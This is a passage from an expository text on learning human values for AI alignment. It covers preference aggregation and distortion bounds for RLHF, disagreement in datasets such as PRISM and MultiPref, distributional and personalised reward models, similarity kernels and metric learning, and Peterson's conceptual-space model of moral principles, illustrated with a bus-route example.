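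Ge and colleagues propose a different rule. It counts how many other options each option beats by a majority, then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the option with the highest count among those that some set of weights could put there without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both axioms, but apart from unanimous preferences it uses only the direction of each majority, so it discards most of the limited evidence about strength of preference that the vote shares contain. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than Bradley-Terry on synthetic and real data.

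Large groups seldom agree unanimously, so Pareto optimality protects them only weakly. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. In that case, a reward model that violates Pareto optimality could prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than the alternative.

### How much average value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of pooling comparisons by its distortion:

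best achievable average value / average value that the method achieves

They take the worst case over all possible populations. They assume that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1, that everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with the same β, and that the learner has unlimited data but only one comparison per person. No method can then guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

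which is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.5 at β = 5.

The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. At β = 5, suppose 2.5 per cent of people value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special option at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits almost exactly evenly, so a learner can't tell which option is special. The special option's average value is 0.025, against about 0.01 for each of the others, and with many options a guess will almost always miss it. If the learner had many answers from each person and knew who gave them, it could estimate each person's values separately and avoid this loss.

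Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback can do worse than this minimum. If there is no limit on how far the tuned model can drift from the starting model, the distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the bound above. If drift is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when judges mostly compare each of two options with a third that the starting model hardly ever produces. The fitted scores then describe those comparisons well, but the tuned model has to choose between the first two options, which judges have rarely compared with each other.

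Nash learning from human feedback matches the minimum in all these settings. It searches for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other allowed policy, the rule suggested earlier for circular preferences. However, its bound applies only to the average over the whole population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, obtain the same bound for many overlapping groups at once by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. To test this, they simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under their method, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

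These results depend on comparing strength of preference between people. The special option is best on average only because 1 for a member of the minority counts 100 times as much as 0.01 for anyone else. The shared β makes such comparisons possible by assuming that people with equally strong preferences are equally consistent.

### Measured disagreement

Most preference datasets do not record who gave each answer. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated the models' answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers linked each score to an anonymous identifier and a survey of the participant's background and values.

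No model suited most people. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of coming first among the four that a participant saw. The rankings also depended on who was asked. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. In a simulation where 100 white Americans chose a model for everyone, the average result was good, but non-white participants were worse off than when a representative panel of 100 chose.

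Disagreement about values explains only part of the variation in the ratings. *PEARL* (2026) finds that the average rating per person has a standard deviation of 11.5 points across 1,395 PRISM participants, but some people may use the slider more generously than others. Participants also asked their own questions, so they were mostly rating different answers. People can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in which the same person rated an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart, and sometimes as much as 90.

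A cleaner measure requires several people to judge the same pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1 per cent of them. On 2,885 pairs, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6 per cent of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2 per cent. Yet both groups ranked the six language models identically, because most of these differences cancelled out in the averages. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so identical rankings are poor evidence that the choice of judges doesn't matter for training one.

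Disagreement can also stay hidden because the candidate answers are too alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences varied widely within each country, for instance between answers reflecting traditional values and answers reflecting secular ones. But when they drew four answers independently from a language model, the set included one that reflected traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 per cent. They used this technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons and more than 2,500 sets of answers that at least ten people judged. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that participants marked only their favourite of four answers, so the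 data don't show how they would rank the other three or, unlike PRISM's slider, how strongly they preferred one answer to another.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each answer, to represent how much people disagree about it. One version predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer, like the Gaussian reward model described earlier. Another predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. Both versions predict a comparison by calculating how often a score drawn for the first answer would be higher than one drawn for the second.

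The fitted model also gives a measure of how much hidden context matters:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within an answer)

They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which some judges chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. With the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The conflict could therefore be detected from r² without data on which instructions each judge had followed.

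A developer can then score an answer by a low point in its range instead of its mean. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. In the version with evenly spaced scores, scoring by the lowest 1 per cent of the range reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

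On Maria's route, a cautious score like this could protect the passengers whose stops the express would skip. It could also let a very small group block anything it strongly dislikes. Both the mean and the low point put different people's scores on one scale, which assumes that the strengths of their preferences are comparable. The method also draws the two scores independently, so it can't represent that the people who dislike the express are the same ones who love the stopping bus.

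### A value function for each person

If the learner knows who gave each answer, it can fit a separate function for each person. Few people give enough answers for this, so most methods build each function from shared components. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, represent person i by

eᵢ = V · wᵢ

where V is a set of components learned from everyone and wᵢ is that person's own list of weights. The result is a block of numbers that goes in front of each prompt and changes how the language model answers. Training uses direct preference optimisation, with part of the loss computed from the person's own block and part from a generic one, which the model uses for people it has no data on. Another approach describes each person by an ideal point in a space with a shared similarity metric.

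The researchers brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years for a blind comparison of four models. When participants saw one answer from each, they chose the personalised model 32 per cent of the time, a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences 28 per cent, the original model 22 per cent, and a model given a written description of the participant 18 per cent. After longer conversations, they rated the personalised model 5.8 points above the original on a 100-point scale and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a diverse group, and only about 1.5 points came from personalisation. Both trained models also flattered people more and wrote longer answers, which participants tended to reward.

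The gain could be small even if people want different things. PRISM has only about 45 ratings per person, and the pooled model can already adapt to some differences because people with different interests ask different questions. People's judgements are also inconsistent, which limits what any model can achieve. The language model that a participant rated highest was the one they ranked first only 69 per cent of the time.

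Learning a separate value function for each person avoids having to compare how strongly different people hold their preferences, as long as each person can have their own answer. A chatbot can give Maria and her neighbour different replies, but the bus company has to run one service for both of them, so it still needs a way to combine their functions.

Richer questions can sometimes reveal each person's values even when the answers are anonymous. In *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026) consider two people who both answer every question, without showing who gave which answer. One question asks how much they would pay for an electric car with a range of 400 kilometres if one with a range of 200 kilometres costs €30,000. The answers might be €34,000 and €43,000. They prove that a finite series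 of such questions identifies both value functions if the answers are exact and each function is a sum of one term per feature, where each term is made of straight segments that meet at known points. These answers provide far more information than one noisy choice from each of many strangers.

### Weighting people by reliability

Some disagreement comes from judges who are careless or deliberately give wrong answers. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, fit one reward function for everyone and a trust weight αₖ for each judge k:

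P(judge k prefers A to B) = σ(αₖ × (v(A) − v(B)))

A weight near zero means the judge's answers contain little information, and a negative weight means the learner should reverse them. During training, a judge's weight tends to rise when their answers agree with the current scores and fall when they disagree. Reversing the sign of every score and every weight leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the method must assume that reliable judges outnumber adversarial ones. In simulations where this was true, it found the correct signs about 99 per cent of the time.

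The method also assumes that everyone is judging the same underlying value, which is reasonable for a robot that should open a door but not for the bus route. The 20 passengers near the skipped stops almost always choose the stopping bus. If the majority has a weight of 1, the best fit gives these passengers a weight of −6, so their objections would count as further evidence for the express. The express then has a lead of 1, compared with 0.34 when all the answers counted equally.

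The formula contains only the product of the trust weight and the gap in value, so a judge who is twice as consistent gives the same answers as one who cares twice as much. Hosseini and colleagues interpret the weight as reliability, while Gölz and colleagues assume equal consistency and interpret the same differences as strength of preference. Separating the two requires other evidence, such as how long each passenger would wait for the bus they prefer. Someone must still decide whether a ten-minute wait counts the same for Maria as for her neighbour.

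## Judging new situations by their similarity to known ones

The bus company can ask passengers about its existing services, but it may also want to know how they would value a tram, which none of them has ridden. A learner can only estimate this from how similar the tram is to services passengers know. That similarity depends on the features the learner uses to describe each service. If the only features are journey time and fare, a tram and a bus that both take 20 minutes and cost £2 must get the same value, even if passengers prefer one to the other.

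### When the description leaves something out

*Data for IRL*, an essay on the evidence that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs, describes an agent that picks up a key in one corner of a grid, then uses it to open a chest in another corner and receives a reward. If the learner's data show where the agent is but not whether it has the key, the walk to the first corner looks pointless as a way of reaching the chest. Maximum entropy IRL inferred that there must be some reward along the way and missed the connection between the key and the chest. Maximum causal entropy IRL handled this case much better, but according to the essay it does not solve the general problem of missing features.

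As with Maria's dislike of cycling in the rain, more data would not make up for the missing feature, because standing at the chest with the key and standing there without it have the same description. The mistake can cause failures when something changes. For example, if someone moved the key to a third corner, a program that had learned a reward for visiting the first corner would still go there.

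When a learner records every detail of a situation, it is harder to tell which details matter to the person. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup around a laptop instead of over it. From one demonstration, a learner with a very detailed description could equally conclude that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths. It would need many varied demonstrations to rule these out. With a short list of the right features, one demonstration might be enough. But if the list omits a feature, a larger neural network that takes the list as input can't recover it.

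### Predicting a value from similarities

A kernel is a function that gives the similarity between two situations, for example 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing relevant in common. Suppose someone rates theft −1 and returning a lost wallet +1, and the similarity between these two acts is 0. The predicted value of a new act is then

similarity to theft × (−1) + similarity to returning the wallet × (+1)

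Keeping extra change that a cashier hands over by mistake might have similarities of 0.8 and 0.1, which gives −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7. Telling a shopkeeper about an error on the bill might have similarities of 0.2 and 0.6, which gives −0.2 + 0.6 = +0.4.

An act that resembles neither theft nor returning a wallet gets a prediction of 0, and so does an act with a similarity of 0.5 to each. Gaussian process regression makes the same predictions but also measures how uncertain they are. Here the variance is 1 minus the sum of the squared similarities, so it is 1 for the unfamiliar act and 0.5 for the act that partly resembles both. A cautious system could use the variance to decide when to ask a person.

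When the rated acts resemble each other, simply adding up would count the same evidence twice. Suppose the person also gives +1 to returning a lost purse, which has a similarity of 0.9 to returning a wallet, and a new act has a similarity of 0.6 to both. Adding the two contributions gives 1.2, which is higher than either rating. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the correct formula for this case:

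prediction = k(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c)

where y₁ and y₂ are the ratings, k is the similarity of the new act to each rated act, and c is the similarity between the rated acts. The prediction is 1.2/1.9, or 0.63. For longer lists of acts, a computer makes the same kind of correction using the whole table of similarities.

The formula is more sensitive to errors in k than to errors in c. Underestimating k by 0.1 lowers the prediction from 0.63 to 0.53, while underestimating c by 0.1 raises it only to 0.67. Wynn and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that errors about how new acts relate to rated ones generally do more harm than errors about how the rated acts relate to each other.

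### What makes a measure a distance

Instead of a similarity, a learner can use a distance, which is small when two situations are alike. Mathematicians call a distance d a metric if it satisfies three axioms for all situations x, y and z:

- d(x, y) is never negative, and is 0 only when x and y are the same.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x).
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality.

A description without the key breaks the first axiom, because it puts two different situations at a distance of 0.

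Human similarity judgements break the axioms too. In 1977 Amos Tversky reported that people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. People tend to use the more prominent item as the standard of comparison, so they say that an ellipse is like a circle rather than the reverse. Tversky proposed that people count the features two things share and subtract those that only one has, giving more weight to the features of the thing they are asking about. Suppose the two countries share five features, North Korea has two others that come to mind and China has ten, and the weights are 0.8 for the country in question and 0.2 for the standard. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 5 − 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.4, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = −3.4. No metric can reproduce this, because a metric allows only one distance for each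 pair.

The evidence against the triangle inequality is harder to interpret. People find dogs similar to wolves and wolves similar to bears, but not dogs similar to bears. Distances of 1, 1 and 5 would violate the inequality. But ratings have no natural zero, so it is equally valid to add 3 to each distance, and the resulting 4, 4 and 8 satisfy it.

The similarities in a kernel have to be consistent with one another, and reasonable human judgements may not be. Suppose someone judges that stealing from a millionaire to fund a hospital has a similarity of 0.9 to theft and 0.9 to giving to charity, and that theft and giving to charity have a similarity of 0. These judgements are reasonable, because the act resembles theft in how the person gets the money and charity in how they spend it. But the variance of the prediction would be 1 − 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.62, and a variance can't be negative, so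 the learner has to change at least one of the similarities. Psychologists have argued that there is no single answer to how similar two things are, because people weigh features differently in different tasks. A similarity metric for value learning therefore has to specify the respects in which it compares situations.

### Specifying a distance or learning one

An objection to this approach is that defining the right distance may be as hard as defining the right values. To say that stealing a coin is closer to stealing a car than to borrowing a coin, someone has to decide that consent matters more than the sum involved, which is already a moral judgement. Simple distance formulas often fail even when no moral question is involved. Changing the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small for anyone to notice can make an image classifier label it a gibbon. A formula can show that the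 two pictures are almost identical pixel by pixel, but nobody has one for how far apart the concepts of a panda and a gibbon are.

The usual reply is that a distance between situations can be learned from data instead of written as a formula, as face recognition systems learn a distance between photographs. Different purposes can also use different distances, just as a pilot and a driver use different distances between the same two towns. People who disagree about what is good may still largely agree about which situations are similar, so data from many people could help to learn a distance that all of them can use.

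I think this reply is correct but incomplete, because a learned distance is only as reliable as its training data, and the classifier that confuses pandas with gibbons also learned from examples.

### Teaching features one at a time

In Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues' method, people teach the features before they teach the reward. To teach a robot arm what it means to be near a laptop, a person guides the arm from directly above the laptop to a safe distance, a movement the researchers call a feature trace. They assume that the feature's value never increases during the trace, so every pair of positions gives a comparison. A trace of 31 positions, about the average length in one of their experiments, gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 comparisons. A neural network is then fitted to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, as a reward model would be, but its score measures how near the arm is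 to the laptop, not how good that is. Training also pushes the scores at the start of all the traces towards one value and the scores at the end towards another.

The robot can also detect that it may be missing a feature. When a person pushes the arm to correct it, the robot calculates whether an easier push would have produced the same change in the features it knows. If so, the person was probably trying to change something else. The robot then assigns the push a low β, the measure of reliability in Boltzmann rationality, and asks for a new feature if β is below a threshold. However, a clumsy push could also produce a low β.

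In a user study, 12 people each taught three features to a simulated robot arm, using ten traces per feature. Their features were much more accurate than untrained ones and did not differ significantly from features taught by experts, although Bobu and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the two are equally good. When experts taught the features, the rewards the robot learned usually worked better in new positions than those a neural network learned directly from demonstrations. The results were less clear when novices taught them.

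This approach requires people to identify each feature and show how it varies. That is practical for distance from a laptop, but Maria might find it hard to list everything that makes a journey pleasant.

### Asking which situations are alike

Similarity questions avoid the need for a list. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show a person three movements of a robot and ask which two are most alike. A neural network gives each movement a position in a space and learns to put similar movements close together. If the person picks A and B, leaving C as the odd one out, the loss is

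max(0, d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α) + max(0, d(A, B) − d(B, C) + α)

where d is the squared distance between two positions and α is a margin.

Suppose Maria says that the bus and the ferry are more alike than either is to the bicycle, but the network has placed the bus at 0, the bicycle at 1 and the ferry at 3 on a line. With α = 1, the loss is (9 − 1 + 1) + (9 − 4 + 1) = 15. If training moves the ferry to 1 and the bicycle to 3, the loss falls to 0. The learner still needs ordinary preference comparisons to find out which journey she prefers, and it describes each journey in those comparisons by its new position.

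In simulations with a robot arm, 2,037 numbers described each movement, but the simulated person cared about only four features, such as the distance to a laptop. A description learned from 100 similarity questions was no better than a random one. With 1,000 questions, it led to more accurate predictions of preferences than any of the alternatives. One alternative, a description learned from the same number of preference questions, often did worse than a random one, which the researchers attribute to accidental patterns in the preferences.

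Ten people, mostly with technical backgrounds, each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions about a robot arm. A description learned from the similarity answers predicted the true features about twice as well as a random one. It also improved predictions of each person's preferences, and it worked almost as well for a person whose own similarity answers had not been used to learn it. This suggests that other people's similarity judgements can help a system learn someone's preferences.

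The improvement was much smaller than in the simulations, and the study compared the method only with a random description. The study used just two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, and the researchers explained both before asking any questions. It therefore shows that people can communicate features they have just heard about, but not that similarity questions can uncover features nobody has mentioned. Some participants also found it hard to choose when one pair matched in height and another in distance. Their answers may have depended on which feature they cared about more, although the method assumes that similarity judgements are independent of preferences.

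### A shared metric and a personal ideal point

An ideal-point model can learn a metric from preferences alone. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the basic model in 1950. It represents options as points in a space, and each person by the point they would like best. The closer an option is to that ideal point, the more the person likes it. (Some philosophers similarly represent a moral principle as a region in a space of situations.)

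With ordinary straight-line distance, the model assumes that every feature matters equally and that features do not interact. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, give the example of a shopper whose favourite material for a $50 pair of shoes might not be their favourite for a $200 pair. They use a Mahalanobis distance instead:

squared distance = (x − u)ᵀM(x − u)

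where x is the option, u is the ideal point, and M is a table of weights for the features and their interactions. Suppose that for Maria the squared distance is t² − tc + c², where t is how much longer a journey is than her ideal, in tens of minutes, and c is how much more comfortable it is. For a journey of ideal length, c = 0 is best. For one that is 20 minutes too long, the squared distance is 4 at c = 0 but 3 at c = 1, so she wants extra comfort. Straight-line distance would make c = 0 best for both.

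*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) extends the model to many people, who share one metric M but each have their own ideal point. This separates the similarity between journeys from the similarity between people's tastes. Maria and her neighbour may agree that the ferry is similar to the bus, even if Maria's ideal point is near both and her neighbour's is far from both.

Sharing the metric reduces the number of questions each person has to answer. In d dimensions, M contains D = d(d + 1)/2 independent numbers and each ideal point contains d. If K people take part, there are D + dK unknowns, so each person must supply at least d + D/K comparisons on average.

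| Dimensions | One person alone | Each of d people | Each of very many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 5 | just over 3 |
| 10 | 65 | 15.5 | just over 10 |
| 100 | 5,150 | 150.5 | just over 100 |

Up to a constant factor, d comparisons per person are therefore enough once the number of people is at least comparable to d. These exact counts assume that each answer reveals the precise difference between two squared distances. Canal and colleagues prove that the required number grows in much the same way for noisy choices between two options, but with larger constants. They also show that the comparisons must cover at least D + d + 1 different options, which is 66 in ten dimensions and 5,151 in a hundred. If only r combinations of features matter, a large enough group needs only about r comparisons per person.

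They tested the model on the colour preferences of 48 people, who had compared every pair of 37 colours. The colours were points in a three-dimensional space designed so that equal distances look equally different. A learned metric, which depended mostly on lightness, predicted people's choices much better than the distances in that space did. With fewer than 20 comparisons per person, one shared metric predicted slightly better than a separate metric for each person. With more comparisons, separate metrics predicted better, which suggests that people weighted the aspects of colour differently.

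Asking each person even d questions may be impractical when d is in the hundreds, as it often is for the numerical descriptions that neural networks produce. In *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove that if each person makes d or fewer comparisons, even comparisons from infinitely many people generally provide no information about the metric.

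A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the only feature is the length of a journey, x, and its squared distance from a person's ideal length, u, is m(x − u)². One person's answer shows that this squared distance is 3 greater for a journey of length 0 than for a journey of length 1. Then m(2u − 1) = 3, which fits m = 1 with an ideal length of 2, but also m = 3 with an ideal length of 1. A second person's answer adds an equation but also another unknown ideal length. A second answer from the same person could determine both values. If she finds lengths 1 and 3 equally good, her ideal length must be 2, so m must be 1.

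The impossibility result applies to options in general position, which roughly means that they follow no special pattern. But options often belong to categories that vary in only a few ways. If a category varies in r ways, Wang and colleagues show that r + 1 comparisons per person, from enough people, can determine the metric within that category. Combining the results across categories then gives the full metric, provided that the categories together cover enough directions. In simulations with ten dimensions and 80 categories that each varied in one way, two comparisons per person were enough to recover the metric fairly well. The method has not been tested on real preferences, which may not fit such neat categories.

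### Testing whether human-like similarities help

Wynn and colleagues tested whether a model generalises better when its similarity judgements match people's. They call this match representational alignment, and measure it as the rank correlation between the similarities that a person and a model give to the same pairs of situations. The correlation is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order.

In one study, researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of acts, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver and buying a coffee. Two hundred people rated how similar the acts were, with more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. The researchers assumed that the order of the acts in a pair didn't matter, an assumption that Tversky's results call into question. Another 200 people, 20 for each of ten kinds of value, rated the acts from 0 to 100, and the researchers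 averaged their ratings.

In each experiment, the learner used similarities from one of 20 language models as its kernel. The models' representational alignment was low, ranging from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4 had the highest. The learner first practised on 25 of the acts for 1,000 rounds. In each round, it chose one of ten acts and received that act's average human rating, with a little noise. It then chose among the other 25 acts without further feedback, so it had to rely on their similarity to the acts it knew.

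For nine of the ten values, the learner chose better new acts when the model's similarities were closer to people's. The table gives the correlation between this closeness, called representational alignment, and the average rating of the new acts the learner chose.

| Value | Alignment over all pairs | Alignment over pairs of a practised and a new act |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.77 |
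| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Effect on social status | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Effect on popularity | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.06 |

The correlations are higher in the last column, as the theory predicted, because the learner relies on these pairs to judge new acts. During practice, the benefits were smaller and less consistent. For four values, including morality, learners with better alignment chose slightly more acts rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these acts were rated just below 50, and that the same learners chose far fewer very bad acts.

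Difficulty was the exception, with the researchers reporting no significant benefit for new acts. They suggest that this is because what is difficult varies from person to person. But when they gave the learner people's similarity ratings, the new acts it chose had an average difficulty rating of 66, compared with 43 when its similarities came from the length of the descriptions. Human similarities may therefore contain some information about difficulty, even though small differences in alignment between language models did not help.

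The length-based similarities came from a control task, in which the learner had to find the acts with the longest descriptions. During practice, length-based similarities scored an average of 80 on this task and human ones 70, so human similarities are not better for every purpose. For morality, human similarities scored 80 and length-based ones 44. On new acts, neither kind worked well for finding long descriptions, but human similarities still worked better for morality. The learner chose about 18 immoral acts in 1,000 rounds with human similarities and about 438 with length-based ones.

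Differences in performance between language models could reflect other differences between them, so Wynn and colleagues also moved each model's similarities gradually towards the human ones. This improved performance for every model. In separate simulations, they corrupted a perfect set of similarities by varying amounts. Beyond a certain level of corruption, the learner did worse than one that ignored similarity and learned about each act separately.

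The acts were chosen for their moral interest, so people may have called two acts similar partly because both seemed wrong. The similarity ratings would then already have contained some of the values that the learner was supposed to find.

The language models are also old. The newest that supplied similarities date from 2024, and models of that generation could already do the task without a kernel. When the researchers asked nine chatbots to choose acts directly, most averaged less than one immoral choice per experiment. This left little room for improvement, so the correlation between alignment and the average rating was only 0.1. Current models would need a harder test, perhaps one about the values of a particular person. The experiment used averages over groups of people in the United States, so it does not show whether Maria's own similarity judgements would help a system learn what she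 values.

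## Moral similarity: treating like cases alike

A learner that predicts values from similarity, as in the last section, still needs a number for each situation it knows, such as −1 for theft. Some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to do without these numbers. Aristotle held that people should treat like cases alike, and common-law judges decide many new cases by asking which earlier ones they resemble. A system that learned which situations are morally alike could decide new cases the same way, without anyone first writing down a utility function.

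### Concepts as regions

This approach borrows a theory that the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors published in 2000, which treats a concept as a region in a space where similar things lie close together. In a space of colours, light blue is closer to ice blue than to mahogany red, and the concept "blue" is the region containing all the blues. Natural concepts form convex regions, so any colour on the straight line between two blues is also blue. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) describes the centre of the region as the concept's prototype and the things nearest to it as the most typical.

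One can also start from the prototypes and assign every point in the space to the nearest one, which divides the space into Voronoi regions, one for each prototype. On this account, a child who knows a few typical birds and fish can tell that a penguin is a bird without learning a definition, because a penguin is more like a crow than any typical fish.

### Five principles on a map

The philosopher Martin Peterson applied the theory to ethics in his 2017 book *The Ethics of Technology*, and later proposed it as a way to align autonomous systems with human values. Each point on Peterson's map is a case, meaning a situation in which someone has to choose what to do. Each region belongs to one of five principles, which say that a technological intervention is right only if it meets a condition:

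- Cost-benefit: its benefits exceed its costs, for everyone affected, by more than those of any alternative.
- Precaution: people take reasonable measures against threats that are uncertain but not negligible.
- Sustainability: it causes no significant long-term depletion of natural, social or economic resources.
- Autonomy: it does not reduce people's independence, self-governance or freedom.
- Fairness: it does not lead to unfair inequalities among the people affected.

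Peterson's argument has two premises. The first, which is hard to dispute, is that if two cases are alike in every morally relevant respect, any principle that applies to one also applies to the other. The second is that the principle whose prototype most resembles a case should govern that case. "Treat like cases alike" does not imply the second premise, because a case can closely resemble a prototype and still differ from it in the one respect that matters.

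Suppose the prototype for autonomy, internet censorship in China, is at (0, 0) on a map, and the prototypes for cost-benefit and fairness are at (4, 0) and (0, 4). Maria's bus company wants to track passengers' phones to plan its routes, and people's similarity judgements place this plan at (1, 1). The plan is 1.4 from the autonomy prototype and 3.2 from the other two, so the autonomy principle applies. If larger savings moved the plan to (2.5, 1), it would be 2.7 from autonomy and 1.8 from cost-benefit. Only the cost-benefit principle would then apply, even though the passengers would have no more privacy than before.

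Peterson softens these sharp boundaries by allowing several prototypes for each principle. Suppose autonomy has a second prototype at (1.5, 0) and cost-benefit has a second at (6, 0). There are four ways to pick one prototype for each of the two principles, and in three of them the plan at (2.5, 1) is closest to autonomy. Autonomy therefore applies to a degree of about three quarters, and cost-benefit to one quarter.

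### Testing the map on students

In *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, Verheyen and Peterson (2020) tested whether people's similarity judgements produce such a map. They surveyed 475 engineering students at Texas A&M University and excluded those who failed an attention check, did not understand the instructions or admitted to making too little effort, which left 392.

The students read ten cases of 100 to 200 words each, two for each of the five principles. The precautionary cases, for example, were the launch of the space shuttle Challenger despite an engineer's unproven warning, and a possible ban on a solvent that might cause cancer. Each student rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs from 1 to 7, and also chose which principle, if any, should apply to each case. 173 students chose the principles first, and the other 219 rated the similarities first.

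To build the map, Verheyen and Peterson averaged the ratings for each pair and subtracted the result from 8, so a pair with an average similarity of 6 had a dissimilarity of 2. They then used multidimensional scaling, which positions the cases so that the distances between them match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle were close together, and each principle had its own region. In two dimensions, autonomy and fairness overlapped. The maps for the two groups looked much the same, so seeing the principles first made little difference.

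The maps fitted the ratings better than chance, but only narrowly on one of two tests. The mismatch between distances and ratings, called stress, was 0.155 and 0.167 for the two groups in two dimensions, and 0.088 for both in three. Random numbers gave an average stress of 0.235 in two dimensions and 0.140 in three, and the thresholds for passing were 0.174 and 0.092. The second test compared the maps with maps of shuffled ratings, and they passed it by a wider margin.

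The averages were extremely stable, with a reliability of 0.99 in both groups. Individual students agreed much less. The correlation between two students' ratings averaged 0.29 in the first group and 0.23 in the second. These figures are compatible because averaging cancels out individual differences. If n people have an average correlation of r with each other, the standard formula is

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

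which gives 0.99 for 173 people and a correlation of 0.29. Even with a correlation of 0.05, 2,000 people would reach 0.99. A high reliability therefore shows that another group of the same size would produce nearly the same averages, but not that its members would agree with each other.

With fewer people, the map often failed at least one of the two tests. Verheyen and Peterson checked this by drawing 100 random samples of each size from each group and counting how many failed.

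| People in the sample | Two dimensions, group 1 | Two dimensions, group 2 | Three dimensions, group 1 | Three dimensions, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 30% | 50% | 37% |
| 40 | 19% | 14% | 28% | 9% |
| 80 | 6% | 3% | 14% | 1% |

The map also depended on having two cases for each principle. There are 32 ways to keep only one case per principle, and most of the resulting maps were not clearly better than maps of shuffled ratings. This may be partly because five cases are too few for a strong test, since almost any set of distances between five points fits fairly well in three dimensions. But Verheyen and Peterson conclude that most of the structure came from the similarity between the two cases for each principle. That is a problem for Voronoi regions, whose boundaries depend on the distances between different principles. Those longer distances are probably not pure noise, because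 a map built only from the students' choices of principle had a similar layout.

### Similar in what respect?

Shrader-Frechette (2017), in a review of Peterson's book, objected that it makes no sense to ask how similar two cases are without saying in what respect. One person might compare them by how catastrophic the consequences could be, and another by how fair they are. They would be answering different questions, so the average of their answers would mean little. Lokhorst (2018), in another review, made the same objection and listed more than a hundred virtues that people might have in mind.

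Peterson replied that the critics had misunderstood multidimensional scaling, which does not require anyone to name the dimensions in advance. The researcher finds positions that fit the ratings and interprets the dimensions afterwards. This answers the claim that the question is meaningless, but people could still interpret similarity differently.

The survey shows that the averages have a common structure, which the critics had doubted, but not that the students shared one notion of moral similarity. Suppose half the students had judged by consequences and half by fairness, with a correlation of 0.6 between students in the same half and none between students in different halves. The average correlation would be about 0.3, and the reliability of the averages would again be 0.99. Two large groups with this mixture would also produce matching maps.

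Another analysis provides some evidence against such a sharp split. It used the same map for every student but let each student weight the dimensions differently, and none of these weights was close to zero. The students therefore seem to have differed more in how much each consideration mattered to them than in which considerations they used. Those who fitted the shared map poorly were more likely to choose principles other than the intended ones.

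Even so, the average map would be a poor guide to Maria's own judgements. With correlations this low between individuals, one student's ratings would correlate at only about 0.5 with the group average. Some of the difference must be carelessness rather than disagreement, but we can't tell how much from the survey, because each student rated each pair only once.

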